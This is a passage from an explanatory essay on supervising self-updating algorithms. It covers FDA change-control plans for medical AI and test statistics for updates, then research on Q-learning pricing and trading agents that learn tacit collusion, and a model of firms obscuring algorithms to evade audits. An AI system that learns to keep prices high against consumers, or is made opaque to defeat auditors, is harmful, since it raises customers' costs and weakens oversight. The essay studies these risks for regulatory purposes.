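4. Update procedures: how the manufacturer will install the update, tell users about it and monitor the device afterwards.

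The plan ends with an impact assessment. For each change on its own, the assessment compares the modified device with the unmodified one and weighs the benefits and risks. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

A manufacturer that can't resolve an update's test failure records the failure and does not release the update. It may repeat the test if the cause of the failure had nothing to do with the plan. A significant change outside the plan usually needs a new application. If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

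The guidance is less firm about returning devices to an earlier version. It asks whether the manufacturer will have criteria or a plan for doing so, but only "if applicable". It also asks whether users can decline an update, and whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data on the new version and report clinically meaningful differences. Rerunning the data would be similar to retesting loan applicants' old refusal letters. A doctor would learn that a patient's result had changed, but not necessarily why.

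### An alarm that should go off less often

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, intensive-care software monitors signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Under the plan, false alarms must fall significantly, and sensitivity (the share of real emergencies that set off the alarm) must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's.

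The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original device catches 90% of emergencies and the margin is 3 percentage points. If we treat the 90% as exact, a simple version of the test is

p − 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) ≥ 0.90 − 0.03

where p is the retrained model's sensitivity in the test and n is the number of emergencies in the test data. If the model catches 900 of 1,000 emergencies, the left side is 88.1% and the update passes. If it catches 180 of 200, the sensitivity is the same, but the left side is only 85.8% and the update fails, because so small a test can't rule out a model that is much worse.

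The test doesn't require understanding how the network works. But someone has to decide whether fewer false alarms are worth missing up to three more emergencies in every hundred, and the FDA asks manufacturers which clinical considerations they used to set such limits. The manufacturer can justify that choice even if it can't explain the model.

### Devices that keep learning

The guidance also covers self-updating models, under the name "continuous learning". The FDA says it will consider plans for such devices but regards them as more complex. It advises manufacturers to consult it first and suggests limiting what automatic updates can do. Hatherley adds that continuous updating can blur the line between treating patients and doing research on them, which may call for stronger oversight.

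Manufacturers may propose devices that learn continuously, but this permission does not show that any device learns this way in use. Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) appears to concern GE HealthCare's MIM Contour software, but "self-updating" could also describe a product that the manufacturer retrains, tests and releases by hand under an authorised plan.

### A plan for the lender

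The hypothetical lender could agree on a similar plan with its supervisor. Suppose the supervisor approves the original eight-row model, and the lender wants the model to keep learning from new repayment records.

| Part of the plan | The lender's version |
| --- | --- |
| Permitted changes | The model may change how much its three inputs count. It may not add inputs or move the cut-off of 40. |
| Test data | Recent loans that the lender has not used for training |
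| Performance limit | Predictions at least nearly as accurate as the approved version's, overall and for each listed group |
| Limit on scores | No applicant's score may differ from the approved version's by more than 5 points |
| Record | Every version and every test result, including failures |
| Reverting | The lender returns to the approved version if defaults exceed the prediction by a set amount |

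The earlier update removed the special penalty for having both low income and high debt, and doubled the separate penalties for each. It would violate this plan because it lowered four of the eight scores by 10 points.

With many inputs, the lender couldn't check the limit on scores for every possible applicant. It could instead enforce the limit by running both versions on each application and using

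score = min(max(new score, approved score − 5), approved score + 5)

An applicant with a low income and a new job scores 45 under the approved version and 35 under the new one. The formula gives 40, so the applicant still gets the loan.

This limit also protects the advice in refusal letters. The lender told the refused applicant that a good income would be enough, because the score would then be 45. No update under the plan can lower that score below 40, so the advice stays true however often the model changes. The same is true of any advice that would bring a score to at least 45 under the approved version, even if the model is a neural network that nobody understands.

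This protection can also block justified changes. If people with a low income and a new job really have become too risky, the lender must keep lending to them until the supervisor approves a new version. The tighter the limit, the less the model can learn, and a severe recession could make even a generous limit too tight.

### What counts as a change

Banks face a more basic difficulty. Some guidelines on model risk require firms to follow a set process when they change a model, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a change in an AI model. They cite the Bank of England's observation that complex models may update automatically as new data arrive.

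A lender whose model learned from 10,000 repayments a day would have to go through the process 10,000 times a day if every new parameter value counted as a change. But if only a new training procedure counted, the update that reversed two of the lender's eight decisions would not be a change. The plan above avoids both results by defining a change by its effect on scores. The EU AI Act's exemption for high-risk systems already in use leaves open what counts as a change.

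For models that calculate capital, the definition could determine whether a bank's requirement can fall without anyone approving it. Suppose a supervisor required approval only for changes that lower a portfolio's risk-weighted assets by more than 3%. If a self-updating model lowered them by 1% a month, no single update would need approval, but after a year £600 million would have fallen to about £532 million, a drop of 11%.

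### Small changes that add up

The lender's plan would have the same weakness if it compared each update only with the version before it. Two updates of 5 points each could then add up to the forbidden change.

| Differences from the reference applicant | Approved version | After one update | After two updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (low income) | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| B (high debt) | 50 | 45 | 40 |
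| A and C (new job) | 45 | 40 | 35 |
| B and C | 45 | 40 | 35 |

The first update reverses no decisions, so a supervisor would have little reason to look at it. The second is no larger, but it leads to refusals for two kinds of applicant.

The FDA recommends testing each new version against both the original device and the previous version. Suppose every update to the alarm software lowered its sensitivity by 2 percentage points. If each update were compared only with the previous version, five in a row could pass, and sensitivity would fall from 90% to 80%. If each were also compared with the original, the second would fail, because its sensitivity of 86% is below the limit of 87%. Comparison with the previous version catches the loss of earlier improvements. If earlier updates had raised sensitivity to 96%, an update that lowered it to 90% would match the original but be 6 points worse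 than the version it replaced.

Comparing totals can still overlook a large change. Two versions of the alarm could each catch 900 of the same 1,000 emergencies but miss a different 100. They would have the same sensitivity but disagree about 200 patients. A plan could also limit how many individual results may change, as the lender's limit on scores does.

Changes could also build up over a long series of authorisations. Manufacturers bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the law requires a comparison with the version before any changes under the plan. But once the FDA has cleared a later application that includes those changes, the modified version can serve as the comparison for other devices. The FDA does not intend to review the earlier changes again at that point, but it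 expects a summary of them and of the device's current performance.

### Passing the same test too often

An update can also pass because the manufacturer has tried many times. In the alarm example, a model whose true sensitivity is only 87% has about a 2.5% chance of passing. If the manufacturer tests 20 such models, each on new patients, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

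If the manufacturer tests on the same patients every time, luck affects the results less, because similar models tend to miss the same emergencies. But if the developers find out which 130 of the 1,000 emergencies the model missed, they can overfit to the test set, adjusting the model until it catches most of them without making it any better for new patients.

The FDA recommends keeping test data away from the developers, and asks manufacturers that plan to reuse the data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. It also asks how newer data will supplement or replace older data. It does not limit how many times test data can be used. Recording failed updates helps because a reviewer who knows that an update was the twentieth attempt can treat a narrow pass with suspicion.

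A manufacturer that expects 20 attempts could also make each test stricter. Lowering the chance that a bad model passes each test from 2.5% to 0.125% keeps the chance that any bad model passes in 20 attempts at or below 2.5%. The test would need nearly twice as many emergencies to keep an 80% chance of passing a model as good as the original. This correction accounts for bad models passing by luck, but not for developers having studied the answers, so the manufacturer would still need fresh data.

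New test data are easier to get in lending than in much of medicine. Loans reach the end of their first year every week, while a manufacturer whose device detects a rare disease might wait years for another thousand cases.

### Harm to a small group

Retraining can make a model better on average but worse for some people. Hatherley cites Shen and colleagues (2024), who found that adding new data sometimes lowers a model's overall accuracy or its performance for the group it serves worst.

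Suppose 100 of the 1,000 emergencies in the alarm's test data involve patients with pacemakers.

| Patients | Emergencies | Caught by the original | Caught after the update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without a pacemaker | 900 | 810 (90%) | 828 (92%) |
| With a pacemaker | 100 | 90 (90%) | 75 (75%) |
| All | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 903 (90.3%) |

The update passes the overall test with slightly higher sensitivity than the original, but missed emergencies among patients with pacemakers rise from 10 to 25.

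The FDA asks manufacturers which high-risk groups they will test separately, and how they will detect changes in performance for particular groups after release. The obvious remedy is to apply the 3-point margin to every group. But with only 100 emergencies, a model that still caught 90% of them would fail, because the left side of the formula would be 84.1%. To give an unchanged model an 80% chance of passing, the manufacturer would need about

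n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² = 784

emergencies among patients with pacemakers. A wider margin would need fewer: at 6 points, 196 would be enough, but the manufacturer would have to accept up to six more missed emergencies per hundred in that group.

Testing many groups also makes it more likely that a good update will fail in one of them by chance. A manufacturer that can't collect enough cases could keep the original version for patients with pacemakers and release the update for everyone else. The plan would have to list this as a local change and explain which patients it applies to, and the manufacturer would have to maintain two versions.

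## Trading and pricing algorithms under rules about intent

A change plan tests what a model does, but under some laws a firm's liability also depends on why it acted. In the US, a trader who places orders and then cancels them is guilty of spoofing, a form of market manipulation, only if the trader meant to cancel them from the start. Cartel law punishes competitors for agreeing on prices. Charging high prices without communicating is generally lawful, and *Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that this is also true for algorithms that never communicate.

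If a programmer wrote an instruction to cancel every large order once the price moved, a supervisor could cite it as evidence of intent. A self-learning algorithm may learn to do the same without such an instruction, because it was profitable in training. Trading records might prove that the firm cancelled 98% of its large orders and profited from the price movements. But honest traders also cancel many orders, and perhaps nobody intended these cancellations.

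### A table of profits

Suppose the hypothetical lender and one rival let software choose their interest rates each day. The software uses Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every situation s and action a, which estimates the present and future profit from taking that action. After each action, it updates one entry:

Q_new(s, a) = (1 − α) × Q_old(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

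Here π is the profit just earned, and the last term is the highest entry for the situation s′ that follows. α is the weight given to new experience, and δ discounts later profits. The software usually takes the action with the highest entry but sometimes tries one at random.

Suppose both lenders charge 8% and earn £5,000 a day. If δ is 0.95, carrying on is worth £100,000. The table also values a cut to 7% at £100,000, and the software tries it. The lender earns £9,000 that day, but the best entry for the next situation is only £90,000, because the rival usually responds with a cut of its own. If α is 0.15, the entry for cutting becomes

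0.85 × £100,000 + 0.15 × (£9,000 + 0.95 × £90,000) = £99,175

The table's entry for staying at 8% is now higher than its entry for a cut, so the software stays there. A supervisor could read every number in the table and learn that the software assigns a lower value to cutting than to staying, but none of the numbers represents an aim or an agreement. If a neural network replaced the table, the supervisor would also struggle to put the network's reasoning into words.

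### High prices in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learning algorithms compete in a simulated market. Each algorithm chose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive price to slightly above the monopoly price, and remembered both firms' last prices. It therefore had 225 possible situations and 3,375 combinations of situation and price to evaluate. The algorithms had no knowledge of the market and no instruction to cooperate, and they explored less over time. Each experiment had 1,000 sessions, and a session normally ended when neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

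The researchers measured the profit gain as

Δ = (π − π_N) / (π_M − π_N)

where π is the average profit, π_N the competitive profit and π_M the monopoly profit. Depending on the learning settings, Δ ranged from 70% to 90%. In the main experiment it was 85%, falling to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. It was small when the algorithms had no memory or gave little weight to future profits, which suggests that they had learned to do more than simply charge high prices.

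To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, mostly within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money overall in more than 95% of cases. After small cuts, both prices fell further before recovering. The researchers took this as a sign of punishment, since prices that were simply returning to their earlier level would be unlikely to fall further first.

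*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reproduces this pattern in 1,024 pairs of algorithms but disputes that it is punishment. In 960 pairs, the rival also cut its price after a forced price increase, which is hard to explain as punishment for undercutting. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same point or cycle from all 225 situations, so they would have recovered from any disturbance.

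A single price cut lost money in 92% of the pairs of algorithms, but the best possible strategy against the same rival would have raised an algorithm's profits by an average of 17.5%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stayed high because the algorithms had stopped trying alternatives. The researchers' training differed from the original in some details, but when they retrained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the possible profit gain was still 10.4%.

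This matters legally because collusion requires rewards and punishments under an influential definition by the economist Joseph Harrington, which *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) quotes. Both teams had complete access to very simple algorithms, yet they still disagree about whether the algorithms punish each other. A supervisor with less access to a more complicated algorithm is unlikely to settle the question. The answer may also vary between algorithms. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports that its neural-network agents behaved as the punishment theory predicts.

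### Two routes to the same trading profits

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, extended the question to financial markets. In the July 2025 version of their study, two Q-learning speculators know what an asset is worth before they trade. Heavy buying pushes up the price they pay, so both would earn more if both held back. Each remembers the previous period's price and asset value but never sees the other's orders. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions per experiment, stopping each session once neither speculator's strategy had changed for a million periods.

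When other traders placed few random orders, the algorithms achieved about 75% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make. They earned only about 10% more than competing traders would, because even a perfect cartel would earn about an eighth more. After a large price movement, both algorithms traded aggressively for about two periods and then held back again. When the researchers removed the last price from the algorithms' memory, the extra profit vanished.

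When random orders dominated the market, the algorithms still made large extra profits, but they didn't react when one of them broke the pattern. Here the profits came from a learning error that Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". An algorithm that traded heavily and had bad luck lowered its estimate of how profitable heavy trading was. It then avoided heavy trading, so it never corrected the estimate. If it had good luck, it traded heavily again and soon corrected its estimate. Both algorithms therefore became too cautious, which kept both their profits high.

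In both cases, more collusion made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. A supervisor looking for punishment would find it only in the first case.

Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means a secret agreement, which the Wharton study expressly rules out. The simulated investors lose the same money whether or not the behavior is called collusion, but a prosecutor who has to prove an agreement would face Brown's objection.

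Other critics doubt that the simulations resemble real markets. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices, and cites work in which enough random exploration prevented collusion. Q-learning is also slow. With mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed an average of 850,000 periods to learn, which is 19 months if prices change every minute but more than 2,300 years if they change daily.

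Dou and colleagues reply that trading firms often train such software in simulated markets before using it. But separate training may prevent coordination. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired algorithms from different training runs and switched off learning, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. This might not hold for firms that buy from the same supplier. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), agents with similar training data, or the same underlying model, may share their errors.

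### What authorities have pursued

Evidence from real markets, including a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, suggests that algorithmic pricing can change what customers pay. But market data show only the prices firms charged, not how their software would have responded to a price cut.

The law firm Goodwin (2026) distinguishes three situations: people form a cartel and use an algorithm to run it, competitors knowingly coordinate through common software, and separate algorithms learn to coordinate by themselves. Recent US cases concern shared software or data.

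In August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software. The court held that the hotels' independent decisions to use it were not enough without other evidence of an agreement, according to Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms*. In November 2025, the Justice Department settled with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Cooley's *Navigating Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Software* (2026) explains that RealPage must stop using rivals' confidential data for real-time recommendations. In May 2026, the department settled with the analytics firm Agri Stats in a case about data-sharing reports. Since January 2026, California has prohibited common pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' data, according to JD Supra's *Global Cartel Fines Surge To Highest Level Since 2021*.

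PYMNTS reports that Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, has said that criminal cases still require proof of intent, but that intent "travels with the human decision" to contribute to a system and rely on it. This approach works when competitors knowingly feed their plans into a common program. If the two lenders merely told separate programs to maximise profit, there may be no such decision.

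Later events could supply some of the missing evidence. If an analyst at the lender told the managers that rates rise whenever the software stops testing cuts, and they left it running, the supervisor could prove that they knew. But a firm can know that a rival will match its prices without having an agreement with that rival.

### Why a firm might prefer an opaque algorithm

The supervisor's chance of finding such evidence depends partly on how explainable the firm makes its software. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, model this choice. The firm minimises

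C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) × m × η(x) × F

where x is explainability and p is the probability that the algorithm does nothing wrong. C is the direct cost of changing explainability, including lost accuracy and developers' time. Ψ is the cost of compliance, which falls as x rises because the firm can find faults more easily. The last term is the expected fine: the chance of misconduct, times the chance m of an audit, times the chance η that the audit finds it, times the fine F.

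Suppose the lender has a 20% chance of misconduct and a 50% chance of an audit, and the fine is £10 million. If audits of its opaque model detect misconduct 40% of the time when it has occurred, the expected fine is £400,000. Making the model explainable costs £100,000 and saves £300,000 on internal checks. If the explanations don't help the auditors, the lender gains £200,000. But if they raise the detection rate to 80%, the expected fine doubles and the lender loses £200,000. It may then keep the model opaque or obscure it further.

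In one version of the model, the firm invests in explainability only if

b ≤ η³ × K × F / 4

where b is how much explainability improves detection, η is the detection rate without that investment, and K is the harm from misconduct. Doubling η makes the right side eight times larger, so auditors who are good at examining opaque models give firms less reason to hide.

Requiring firms to disclose how explainable their models are can help or do harm, depending on how explainability affects audits. If it doesn't change how effective audits are, disclosure helps, because a firm can show that it is probably compliant and face fewer audits. If it makes audits much more effective, the supervisor may target the firms with the most explainable models, where it is most likely to find violations. Firms then have a reason to make their models less explainable, and when fines are small, compliance can fall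 too.

Lambin and Raizonville find that society would generally benefit from more explainability than firms choose. They suggest a minimum standard where audits of opaque models find little, though someone would have to define and measure it. They would consider having no audits where audits mainly encourage firms to hide.

The model captures the opposed interests of a firm and its examiner, but it assumes that supervisors never fine an innocent firm. It also bases the fine on harmful conduct, regardless of intent. Under a rule about intent, a readable algorithm may help auditors much less, as the dispute over Calvano and colleagues' tables suggests.

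### Rules that don't depend on a motive

Suppose the two lenders' rates rise from 6% to 8% without any contact between the lenders. The rule determines what a supervisor would have to prove.

| Rule | What the supervisor must show |
| --- | --- |
| Existing cartel law | The lenders agreed |
| Liability for outcomes | Rates were above the competitive level |
| Duty to test and supervise | The lender skipped a required test or ignored the result |
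| Presumption against the firm | The lender can't explain the increase |
| Power to switch off | Leaving the software on risks serious harm |

Liability for outcomes addresses the harm directly and gives firms a reason to look for problems they might prefer not to know about. But the supervisor needs to know the competitive rate. Researchers can calculate it in a market they invented, but in a real market a rate increase might reflect higher funding costs or more defaults. Unless the law also changed for managers, the rule would punish a lender for software that does what its managers could lawfully do themselves.

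A duty to test is easier to supervise, because the supervisor only has to check whether the firm ran the tests. The lender could simulate a rate cut and a rate increase, run its software against different opponents, and see whether it ever undercuts a high-priced rival. According to Baker McKenzie, Mexico's competition authority is considering a related approach, under which software providers could be liable for negligently failing to prevent collusion.

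The lender can't test its software against its rival's without an exchange that could raise cartel concerns, so the supervisor might have to run that test. Software that keeps learning could also change after passing. Despite these weaknesses, this duty seems the most practical of the four rules, because it punishes people for something they could have done differently.

Lambin and Raizonville expect that making firms prove their innocence would strongly encourage explainability, since firms would no longer benefit from hiding how their algorithms work. The firm also has the best access to the evidence. But some accurate models have no short explanation, and a dishonest firm could invent a plausible one. Suppose 10 of 100 firms have colluding software, and nine of those 10 and 60 of the other 90 can't explain their prices. A presumption of collusion would then fall on 69 firms, 60 of which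 had done nothing wrong. The presumption would be fairer if a firm could rebut it with cost data or specified tests instead of an account of how the algorithm set prices, and it would suit civil penalties better than criminal ones.

Switching software off can stop harm quickly and requires no theory of blame. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their open orders at once. But a sudden stop can leave other traders with nobody to trade with, and a slow rise in interest rates might never look like an emergency. The effect may also be temporary. After a change of partner, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms partly recovered their high profits by learning for tens of thousands more periods. At one price a minute, 50,000 periods take about five weeks.

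A supervisor could instead restrict the software's memory. Doing so ended the extra profits in Dou and colleagues' quieter market. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite an experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues in which algorithms with a memory of only their own last price kept prices high even with unfamiliar partners. A supervisor would therefore need to test such a restriction before imposing it.
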